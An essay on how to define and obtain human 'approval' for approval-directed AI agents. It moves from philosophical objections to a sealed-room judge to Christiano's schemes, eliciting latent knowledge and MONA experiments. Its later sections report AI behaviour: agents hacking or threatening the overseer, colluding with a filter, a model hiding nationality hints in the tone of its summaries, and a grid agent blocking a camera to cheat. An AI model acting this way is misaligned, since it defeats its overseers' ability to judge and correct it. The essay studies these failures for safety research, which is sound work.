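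A person can also want to be different from how he is now. Some theories define a person's good as what an informed version of that person would want. Rosati argued that these theories tie the person too closely to his current motives, and so cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If that is right, a copy of Hugh contains both his timidity and his wish to be braver. A few hours in the room may help, since he is more likely to remember the wish in an afternoon than in the ten seconds he usually spends on a schedule.

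### Otto's notebook

A copy made this morning could still rate things differently from Hugh if some of Hugh's thinking depends on things that aren't in the room. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that such things can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

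Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person could look up as part of what that person believes. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, finds the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary. The internet mostly fails these tests, but Hugh's own notes on the pass might meet them. Clark and Chalmers also see no reason in principle why one partner in a very interdependent couple could not hold some of the other's beliefs. If Hugh always asks his sister which drivers are reliable, and accepts her answers as readily as his own memories, some of his beliefs about the drivers may be partly in her head.

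On this view, the seal removes part of the judge. Clark and Chalmers allow for short interruptions: Otto still believes the museum is on 53rd Street while he showers without his notebook, just as Inga still believes it while she sleeps. But Otto doesn't need the address in the shower, whereas a judge sealed in a room for three hours needs his beliefs to give ratings. If Otto were the judge and a briefing proposed meeting at the museum on 51st Street, he would not notice the mistake, and his rating would not express the correct belief he still held.

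Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs. Perfect images of their brains would be identical, so a definition like Christiano's that began from brain images would produce the same model for both. To represent either man's beliefs, the designers would also have to put his notebook in the room.

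Adams and Aizawa reject all this in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. Their chapter opens with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected the coupling-constitution fallacy. The neurons that control a muscle, for example, are not part of the muscle. They argue that whether a process counts as thinking depends on the kind of process it is. In their view, it must involve some meaning that, unlike the meaning of a stop sign, does not come from social convention. They also think the evidence suggests that brains process information differently from notebooks and DVD players.

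In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Adams of Adams and Aizawa) and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits this fallacy. But they say the argument leaves open when thinking really is spread across a person and a tool. They answer that the whole system must take responsibility for what it means. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept it as a logical possibility.

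The designers don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides expect Otto to rate plans badly without his notebook. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the designers have taken away some of his beliefs, and his ratings no longer express the dispositions he had outside. If Adams and Aizawa are right, all of Otto is in the room and he has lost a useful tool. His ratings then express how he would also respond outside if he were at a loss without his notes, but nobody wants Arthur to act on that. In either case, the designers should copy the notebook and leave it on the desk. Like the stored library, it doesn't break the seal, but Hugh's sister can't go in on the same terms because she has news of her own.

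Tools help people think even when they store nothing. Clark and Chalmers cite work by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Pressing a button to turn a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. If losing his usual tools slowed all of Hugh's thinking by that much, which is surely too pessimistic, he would need three hours in the room to do what takes him 54 minutes at his own desk.

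### What Hugh's "no" means

The same reaction can also have different effects in different surroundings. In an online discussion of a later plan for reading people's values from their brains, one participant described a thermostat in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and works a switch. Nobody can tell from the spring whether the thermostat's rough goal is to warm the room or cool it, because that depends on whether the switch leads to a heater or an air conditioner. The participant thought that people's desires likewise depend partly on how their brains connect to the world.

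Suppose Hugh has worked for years with a planner whose first plan always cuts corners. Hugh says no, the planner adds snow chains and a tow truck, and Hugh says yes. In the sealed room, Hugh rates a first plan 0.2 out of habit. Nobody improves the plan, so Arthur holds back the supply trucks and the town goes without supplies. Hugh judges the plan as he would outside, but there his rejection was useful because the planner responded by improving the plan. Arthur could partly fix this by including the plan with chains among the actions Hugh rates. The designers could also warn Hugh, though his habit may persist.

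The plan's author replied that people can refer to things in the outside world by reasoning about what causes their sensations, and that this reasoning happens inside the brain. This may well explain how Hugh can think about trucks he can't see. It helps less with the habit, because the effect of his "no" depends on the planner, whatever Hugh has in mind when he says it.

Some philosophers think that even the meanings of Hugh's words depend on his surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers and taps. People there use the word "water" as we do but mean XYZ. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man is wrong, because "arthritis" covers only diseases of the joints. If his community had used the word more broadly, his brain could have been the same but his belief different, and that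 belief might have been true.

These arguments pose little problem for a short episode. Clark and Chalmers point out that history matters in such cases, and that someone teleported to Putnam's planet would still have beliefs about ordinary water. Hugh likewise still means real trucks after he enters the room. A simulated Hugh probably does too, because his memories come from a man who dealt with real trucks. A strict follower of Putnam might object that the program itself never has. After a century of managing simulated trucks, he might mean those instead.

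Old copies can also misread words whose use has changed. If forecasters started using "storm" for lower wind speeds in 2030, a Hugh recorded in 2026 would take later storm warnings too seriously. The briefing could avoid this by giving him the wind speed.

### The chameleon and the sister

The room can also remove the very conditions that make an action worth taking. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named a mistake that he found in the work of many philosophers, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, explains it using definitions of the following form:

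X is F if and only if, if X were in circumstances C, X would be G.

A definition of this kind fails if putting X in C changes X in a way that matters. For example, suppose a thing is defined as red if it would seem red to normal observers in standard conditions. A shy green chameleon sits alone on a leaf. If anyone looked at it, it would blush and seem red, so the definition counts it as red even while it is green.

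"Hugh approves of an action if he would rate it highly in the sealed room" has the same form, and Hugh's sister shows how it can fail. She has never seen the pass, but she can tell when her brother is rushing. Outside, he signs each night's schedule while the phone rings, and on one night in five he makes a mistake that costs 2 units of value. A call to his sister costs 0.1 and catches half of the mistakes. On average the call is worth

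0.2 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1

so the hurried Hugh outside has reason to make it. In the quiet room he makes such a mistake only one time in fifty, and a call would be worth

0.02 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.08

Arthur considers delaying the schedule until Hugh has consulted his sister. If the judge, who is Hugh in the sealed room, asks whether he himself needs her advice, he sees no reason to approve the delay. He has stopped rushing because he is in the room, so the procedure for consulting him has changed him.

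Suikkanen describes the philosopher Michael Smith's repair to a definition based on what a fully rational version of a person would do. The repair was prompted by the case of a squash player who loses a match and cannot shake his opponent's hand without losing his temper and hitting her. A fully rational version of him could shake hands calmly, so under this definition the real player should shake hands too. Smith instead asks what the rational version, knowing about the real player's temper, would want him to do, which is to stay away from her.

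Approval-direction already works much like Smith's repair, because the judge rates what Arthur should do outside the room. But the judge has to remember what Hugh is like out there. With these figures, the call is worth making only if Hugh makes mistakes on more than 10% of nights. After two peaceful hours, the judge may think the rate is about 5% and turn down a call that Hugh needs. It would help to keep a record of Hugh's past mistakes in the room.

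Advice also can't do everything that a person's own decision can. Suikkanen discusses Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if perfectly rational versions of ourselves would agree to live by rules forbidding it. Southwood rejected a version in which they agree on how *we* should live, because only we can agree to that. Hugh has a similar problem with promises. The judge can approve of Arthur telling a driver that she will have Friday off. But if Arthur tells her that Hugh has promised it, that is false whatever the judge thinks, because Hugh hasn't promised anything.

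In another of Suikkanen's cases, Rick lies, cheats and steals, but he wants to become better and sees a poster for a course in virtue. In some theories, the right moral rules are those that would be best if everyone had fully absorbed them. Nobody in such a world would need the course, so a rule telling people to take it would do no good and would be one more thing to learn. Suikkanen's solution is to drop the assumption that everyone has absorbed the rules and to include the work of teaching them. The designers could similarly leave a ringing phone in Hugh's room so that he would feel the need for his sister's advice. But he would then also make more mistakes about everything else, so reminding him of his faults seems better than reproducing them.

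### Advisers who know more than the person

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that a hypothetical self should decide what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the usual reason, which is that satisfying people's actual desires can fail to benefit them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, though he would love it. On a "full information" account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she accurately understood her options. Sobel lists Peter Railton among those who have defended or developed such accounts, and Smith among those who have defended comparable accounts of reasons for action. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, asks what one's "Ideal Advisor" would have one pursue.

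If ideal adviser theories were right, they might explain why Hugh should accept the judge's ratings. But an ideal adviser knows more than the person he advises, while the sealed judge often knows less, because he gets no news and can't look anything up or phone anyone. Some objections to ideal advisers therefore don't apply to the judge, and others apply more strongly.

Sobel's 1994 objections, which the writer Gwern summarizes online in *Against utilitarianism*, mostly don't apply to Hugh. Sobel argues that an adviser may have to experience lives to compare them properly. If he lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier ones change how he approaches the later ones. If he forgets each life before starting the next, his separate judgments may conflict. A reset Hugh is much like the forgetful adviser, because no single Hugh sees all the ratings. But he is rating a night's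 transport, not a whole life, so he doesn't need to live through the alternatives. The objections apply more to the Hugh in Christiano's 2012 proposal, whose answer governs everything a powerful AI does.

Some replies defend even theories that require full information. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell argued that an adviser's ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and compared it to the rough way people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued that someone could assess a life without adopting its point of view. Gwern suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never make mistakes, since no moral system could meet it. The summary also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy's suggestion that theories which demand less information might escape these criticisms. Using a sealed judge with three hours and a weather report demands very little information.

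Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's claims, that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in our capacity to value things as we do. This applies differently to the sealed judge, because the room removes few limits on what Hugh knows but removes the need to face anyone. Outside, he will meet the drivers in the canteen tomorrow, and that may be part of why he cares what happens to them tonight. Three hours in the room won't make him forget them, but after a century without meeting anyone he had sent over the pass, he might come to think of drivers only as numbers.

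Beaulieu reports Rosati's argument that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority over us, and this doubt applies fully to the sealed judge. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that many philosophers want a person's good to connect with her own motives because otherwise she might have no reason to take an interest in it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. A recent copy of Hugh easily meets this demand because he wants what Hugh wants, but he may no longer meet it after a century alone.

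Sarch (2010) denies that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her in itself, and concludes that Rosati's five arguments for this requirement all fail. If he is right, the judge could be correct about what is good for Hugh even if Hugh could never care about it. That would remove one reason for ignoring the judge, but it wouldn't give the judge authority over Hugh. An ideal adviser can at least claim to know what Hugh would think if Hugh had the adviser's information. When a storm warning arrives after the door closes, Hugh has information the judge lacks, so Hugh can claim to know what the judge would think if the judge had it too.

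### A reason for the seal

David Enoch asked in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* what justifies consulting an improved version of a person. In his watch example, as Sobel summarizes it, charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Enoch thinks the same is true when people define a person's good by her desires, so he sees no reason for them to prefer her informed desires to her actual ones.

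Sobel replies that better information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing between. Someone who wants to know her favourite ice cream might clean her palate between flavours. She does this so that other tastes don't interfere, not to steer the test toward an answer she already thinks correct.

This defence covers some features of Hugh's room better than others. The weather report gives him a more accurate idea of the crossing, and a good lunch stops him from confusing hunger with doubt. But taking away his telephone improves his understanding of the convoy only when the calls would have misled him. News of the bus accident would mislead him, but the driver's advice about the third bend would not. The designers seal the room mainly to get an exact definition, and Enoch could fairly say that this has nothing to do with what is good for Hugh or what he really approves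 of.

The designers could avoid the problem by treating the sealed judge's ratings as evidence of what Hugh would approve of if he had a telephone and a full day to think. They could then defend the seal as they would any other way of getting a usable measurement. But the ratings can be wrong as evidence, and Arthur's rule is to choose the action with the highest expected rating, even when the judge has probably misjudged.

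Alternatively, the designers could announce that "approval" means whatever rating the judge gives. Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against theories that openly redefine a word in this way. This move is honest, but Hugh can still ask why anybody should act for him on the basis of "approval" in the new sense.

### Signing up beforehand

One answer is that the judge represents Hugh because Hugh agreed to it. Suppose Hugh reads a description of the room and signs a form telling Arthur to follow the judge's ratings. In Pitkin's terms, the judge now has authorization as well as resemblance. Murphy mentions critics of Rawls, including Ronald Dworkin, who doubted that agreements made by imaginary people could bind real ones. That objection doesn't apply here, because the real Hugh signed the form and gave the judge an authorization that resemblance alone couldn't provide. But his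 signature doesn't show that the ratings are good, just as winning an election doesn't show that someone will govern well.

But signing the authorization is also a judgment, and Hugh made it while unsealed. He might have signed after a good night's sleep and refused the next day after talking with his sister. Designers who won't rely on his unsealed opinion of convoys have no obvious reason to rely on his unsealed opinion of rooms. They could ask a copy of him in a second room whether to authorize the first, but then someone would have to authorize the second room, and so on without end. Asking the sealed judge to endorse his own room would stop the regress, but a judge who approved of everything would pass that test too.

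It is probably best to settle for an ordinary signature and take more care in getting it. The designers could ask Hugh on five separate days and go ahead only if he signs every time. If the days are independent and he would sign on 90% of them, the chance that he signs all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If he would sign on only half of them, the chance is about 3%. This catches most wavering, though real days are not independent, and a man who has signed four times may sign the fifth from habit. Asking repeatedly does not help if the description he is given misleads him equally on all five days. Showing him a hundred of the judge's ratings, with the judge's written reasons, would help more with that because he would then know what he was authorizing.

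Written reasons are also a form of accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's view that people can rely less on punishing their representatives if they choose ones who already share their aims. Such representatives should still explain themselves, either by giving reasons or in a conversation where both sides ask and answer questions. A copy of Hugh is about as close as possible to a representative with Hugh's aims, and the copy can leave his reasons in a file. He can't discuss them later, because after the reset he doesn't remember them. The designers could start a new session with Hugh's questions in the briefing, but the judge would have no memory of giving the rating he was explaining.

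Hugh should also be able to withdraw his permission. If his friend dies in 2029 and he withdraws it, Arthur must stop using the ratings, because the authority to use them came from Hugh. The function is still exact, but whether Arthur may use it now depends on the Hugh outside, who can change his mind as his life goes on. The designers can therefore define every rating precisely and still not know in advance when Arthur will be allowed to use them.

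Even if Hugh signs with care, he can hand over only decisions that are his to give away, such as where he goes on holiday. He decides about convoys only because his employer put him in charge of them, presumably expecting him to read the storm warnings and answer the phone. The sealed judge does neither, so the employer and the drivers would have to agree to the arrangement before the judge sends anyone over the pass.

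## Definitions of approval that leave the judge in the world

Christiano later decided that the judge didn't have to be sealed off. Looking back on his 2012 definition, which put a recorded person in a hypothetical room, he said that "realistically the box part was never necessary". The designers still need a way to determine what Hugh would think of an action, but they could use a model of Hugh in his usual surroundings or ask him.

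### Fitting a model to Hugh's working days

The 2012 definition needed a program that reproduced everything Hugh did in response to everything he sensed. Suppose the designers instead record only what appears on Hugh's screen at work and how he rates each plan. On 100 nights the forecast reads "light snow, road open". On 70 of them, an experienced driver phones him to say the pass is fine, and he rates sending the trucks 0.9. On the other 30, she doesn't phone, and he rates it 0.4.

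No rule that goes from the screen to a single rating fits this record, because the same screen led to two different ratings. The designers have to let the program give probabilities, and could look for the program p that minimizes

length of p in bits + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is what the screen showed on night i and yᵢ is Hugh's rating. The second term is the cost of correcting the program's predictions. A program that gives the 0.9 rating a probability of 70% pays about 88 bits over the 100 nights. Its expected rating for sending the trucks is

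0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

This average depends on how often the driver happened to phone during the winter when the designers were recording, and nothing in the data shows that anyone phoned. If she retires, Hugh will rate these convoys 0.4, but the model will still predict 0.75. Holding them scores 0.5, so Arthur will keep sending trucks that Hugh would then keep at home.

The loss matters less for decisions that aren't close. Arbital's *Act based agents* uses "act-based" for systems that follow their users' short-term preferences about what to do next. It points out that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. Arbital also suggests that designers who infer values from behaviour could infer how Hugh wants his AI to behave, instead of what sort of world he wants. A much rougher picture of him might then be good enough.

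### Asking the real Hugh

Christiano preferred supervised learning, which trains a system on examples labeled with the right answers. Hugh rates some of Arthur's proposals after looking things up, phoning people and consulting AI assistants, and Arthur learns to predict the rating a proposal would get. Nobody has to define Hugh or reflection mathematically, because the ratings come from Hugh himself after he has reflected.

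Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a full round of this with two learning algorithms, A and B. Suppose A proposes sending the convoy. With 99% probability, the system sends it immediately. The other 1% of the time, it asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, B scores 0 and the system sends the convoy. If B does, the system calls Hugh, who scores both A's proposal and B's challenge as +1 or −1. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

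Hugh can start more agents of the same kind to help him, perhaps one to look for faults in the trucks and another to check the timetable. These helpers work more cautiously than A does, because B gets a chance to object to everything they propose.

If B thinks Hugh will uphold a challenge with probability q, its expected score for challenging is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Not challenging scores 0, so B does better by challenging when q is above one half. A makes its proposal before the system decides whether to review it, and only reviewed proposals affect A's training. A therefore learns to propose whatever would score best if Hugh reviewed it.

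In 1,000 decisions, about 10 reach B. If B challenges three, Hugh has only three to think about and can spend days on each. But a disastrous proposal has at most a 1% chance of being caught, and on average 99 proposals go through between checks, so the drivers' safety depends on what A has already learned. Hugh also never scores a proposal that B lets pass, so his ratings won't reflect a kind of fault that B always misses.

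Christiano's hopes for the scheme depended on three difficult conditions. A has to explain its choices nearly as well as it makes them, which is hard even for existing systems. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than getting it to explain each motor command. Hugh, working with his helpers, has to judge these explanations as if he were as clever as they are, although nobody can tell him the right answers. A must also not find bad plans that nobody can fault. Running the scheme would reveal some weaknesses for Hugh to correct, but Christiano acknowledged that for some problems even a few failures would be too many.

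### What real ratings cost

A real Hugh has to think in real time. Arbital suggests interactions of about a week between people and existing AI systems. That is longer than the few hours at a desk, but the real Hugh loses other advantages. According to Arbital, the hypothetical Hugh could have had hindsight, and could have thought in depth about each of billions of small decisions a second. The real Hugh can manage perhaps 50 week-long reviews a year.

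Arthur also has a reason to choose proposals that distort Hugh's judgment as soon as he looks at them. Some researchers consider this a fatal objection. *Concrete approval-directed agents* distinguishes attacks that allow correction from those that don't. If A misleads Hugh about the brakes, B or one of the helpers can expose the lie. If A threatens Hugh, or takes over his computer and records his approval before anyone consults B, there may be no chance to reply.

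An earlier version of the scheme passed every message from A or B through a slightly less intelligent filter before Hugh saw it. Christiano dropped the filter when he realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come". He thought it more promising to have Hugh approve of how Arthur thinks as well as what it does. Hugh would presumably disapprove of Arthur searching for security holes in his computer, even if he could not have recognized the resulting attack. This approach requires access to Arthur's reasoning, which designers may not have.

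His other worry was that people could manipulate the predictor. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 copies of it run in simulations where somebody has made "Hugh" approve of whatever suits them. A predictor that weighs its possible situations by how many copies are in each will predict the same approval in the real office. Christiano found it hard to say how serious this was, but noted that many people might want to influence a powerful system's predictions if they could do it with few resources. Locking the real Hugh in a room would not help, because the interference never reaches him.

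### A chain of future selves

Christiano later returned to defining a goal for a powerful AI, this time with people who live in the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to get a trained system to report what it knows. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show, even if a thief has tampered with the camera. An appendix covers how people could use such a system if it answered plain questions honestly.

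Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to lock the depot tonight. Each choice leads to a different possible Hugh tomorrow. Today's Hugh asks Arthur about both, including whether they have eaten and whether anyone has hurt them, and picks the one he would rather trust with later decisions. He can also name somebody else if he is about to die or knows someone wiser. Whoever he picks chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. Arthur can ask only today's Hugh, so it has to predict all the later choices. After many steps, the last person in the chain may understand enough to judge the distant future, and Arthur takes the action it predicts that person would like most.

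Arthur mostly has to keep these people safe and gather resources for them to use once they know what they want. It doesn't have to predict their opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues assume that Arthur can protect people and gather resources at the same time, and that people are content to wait while they work out what is good.

Small mistakes could add up over such a chain. A century of daily choices has about 36,500 links. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 97%. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life works the same way, since everyone leaves decisions to the person they will be tomorrow. This is a fair answer to the objection that the chain makes matters worse, but it doesn't show that the chain ends well.

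Christiano told a reader that he had replaced the 2012 definition mainly because an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about something so abstract. He also had a "more minor" concern that the old definition relied on hypothetical people "very unlike those existing in the real world", who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, nobody in the new chain could tell from their surroundings that they were there to settle an AI's goal.

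The reader doubted that this would work. A Hugh living in 2090 has his own life to think about, so it is unclear how anyone would find out what he wants Arthur to do about a depot in 2026. The difficulty with the sealed room would return if they took the obvious approach of copying him into a virtual setting, explaining the situation and asking, because the copy would know that he was not in the real world.

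Christiano replied that people should only have to say what they want for their own futures. If the Hugh of 2090 wants a bridge and Arthur has no steel, that counts against whatever Arthur did earlier that caused the shortage. Hugh doesn't need to know that anyone is comparing histories. But Christiano didn't think a strict version of this could succeed. A wiser Hugh might realize that something went wrong in 2026 and keep quiet about it, because a complaint would favour a history in which he never existed.

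The plan also has to stop Arthur from making the people of 2090 easy to please instead of being useful to them, so Christiano and colleagues want someone from outside a possible world to judge it. That protects the judgment, but it means asking people about a world other than their own, which Christiano was trying to avoid in his reply to the reader.

### Influence that nobody notices

People who live in the world can also be influenced by everyone else in it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and he can find nothing wrong with how he reached that decision.

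They suggest comparing Hugh with the people he might have become. Suppose 1,000 advertisements look equally harmless to him beforehand, and only one would lead him to favor paperclips. Averaging over the 1,000 possible Hughs gives the paperclip view 0.1% of the weight, and nobody has to understand how the advertisement works. But the average depends on which alternatives Arthur considers, including what a rival could have done differently. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could get an AI to answer such questions.

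Averaging can also give the wrong answer when good judgment needs unusual conditions. If people slowly lost their reason in most possible mixtures of air, the Hugh who breathed normal air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour the conditions to which people are adapted, which counts against a century alone with an infinite computer. But they also suggest that an AI might isolate people from some changes until it understood them better, which would partly restore the seal.

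### Training on approval in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments use approval to train agents without trying to define it exactly. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues reward each step with

r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent learns to maximize r for the current step only. The overseer may use almost any information, and could even consult a prediction market or commission a research project, but should not use the actual results of the agent's action.

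This is a much narrower seal than a locked room. Divide the outside events w into w₀, which would happen whatever Arthur did, and o, which results from Arthur's action. MONA requires only that

f(x, s, e, w₀, o, u) = f(x, s, e, w₀, o′, u)

for any two results o and o′. Hugh can read the news and phone the driver, but he has to rate the convoy before he hears whether it arrived. Cohen and colleagues used concrete and a near-vacuum to keep such results from their operator. Here he only has to give his rating in time.

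One experiment shows the problem with basing approval on results. A language model wrote summaries of loan applications that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application from its summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The hints returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary.

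These evaluators were all automated. In one task, a second language model read the whole summary and penalized mentions of nationality. In another, a language model checked whether the agent's tests for code were correct. In a grid game, approval came from a calculation based on the desired behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the nationality penalty by mistake and rewarded mentions instead, but the ordinarily trained model still hid its hints in the tone. The monitor seems to have mattered little in that task, so the task's result is better evidence for the value of short horizons than for the value of a well-informed judge.

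Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by safety. In the most cautious method, the judge, Hugh, approves a step by the agent, Arthur, only if it would help Hugh finish the job himself. Hugh can approve more kinds of steps if he predicts how useful each will be to Arthur, or asks a prediction market. But the market's traders may predict a high score without telling Hugh that Arthur will cheat to get it. Simulating the rest of the job is riskier still, and waiting for the real result amounts to ordinary training. None of these methods stops Arthur from misleading Hugh within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

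Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned approval in the grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera first. In the results released with MONA, the ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent with exact approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced exact approval with the difference between two learned classifiers' estimates, one of the chance of intended behaviour and the other of the chance of cheating. In the best run the agent never visibly cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to the short training, which was 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

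Building on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, would put the judge inside the agent. An agent that wants the eventual approval of Hugh, the human judge, might brainwash him to get it. If it instead submits each plan to Hugh as he is now, he would give the brainwashing plan a low mark because he has not been brainwashed yet. Byrnes expects billions or trillions of plans to need evaluating, which is too many for the real Hugh, so the agent would need a learned substitute for him.

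Byrnes thinks people already carry such substitutes. Someone who takes pride in being honest may know that a trick would impress a person he admires, but he imagines that person's disgust at the plan and drops it. Byrnes attributes this to an inborn "Approval Reward", a pleasant feeling that comes from imagining an admired person's approval. But the substitute knows no more than the original, so it could not judge a proposal from the agent that involved futuristic physics Hugh had never heard of. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was offering an idea and had no plan for building a safe AI.

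### Comparing sealed and open judges

A learned substitute for Hugh resembles a sealed judge in some ways. Its only input is what Arthur gives it. Once training stops, its output can also be exactly defined, but Hugh may disagree with that output.

| Source of approval | Exactness | Information | Exposure to influence | Resemblance to Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed judge | Exact once designers fix the starting state, room, briefing and treatment of chance | The briefing and a stored library | The briefing | Same memories at first, but unusual conditions |
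| Real Hugh, rating a sample | Exact records of past ratings, predictions for everything else | Lookups, phone calls and AI helpers | The proposal and anyone who can reach him | He is Hugh |
| Chain of future selves | Depends on which futures count as possible | Whatever people learn over many years | Everyone in those futures, partly offset by averaging | Close at each step, perhaps distant by the end |
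| MONA overseer | A training reward with no fixed definition of the judge | Anything except the action's results | Mostly the current step | Depends on who or what gives the rating |
| Learned substitute | Exact as a program, uncertain as a model of Hugh | What it has learned of Hugh's knowledge | Errors in training and whatever Arthur shows it | As good as the model |

An exact rating can easily be less accurate than a variable one, depending on what the designers leave out of the room. In the earlier convoy example, the sealed Hugh had no weather report and always rated sending the trucks 0.3, while his informed ratings averaged 0.66, so the sealed rating was always off by 0.36. Suppose an open Hugh's ratings of such plans scatter around 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single rating will typically be off by about 0.2, and the mean of 25 independent ratings by about 0.04. But if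 the room contains the report and lacks only a phone call that would move the rating by 0.02, the sealed rating is more accurate than either.

Designers who average open ratings also have to choose which nights to ask Hugh, and the result depends on that choice. If they ask mostly in July, he will seem fond of mountain roads. They can correct for the season because they know about it, but they can't correct for the driver's phone calls if nobody wrote them down.

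An open Hugh can learn from what happens after he gives his rating. If he approves tonight's convoy and a driver tells him in the morning that the third bend was terrifying, he can rate the next plan lower. A reset Hugh learns of the complaint only if somebody puts it in his briefing. Under MONA, the open Hugh's ability to learn this way gives Arthur no reason to stage a pleasant crossing, because training rewards each step only for its own rating.
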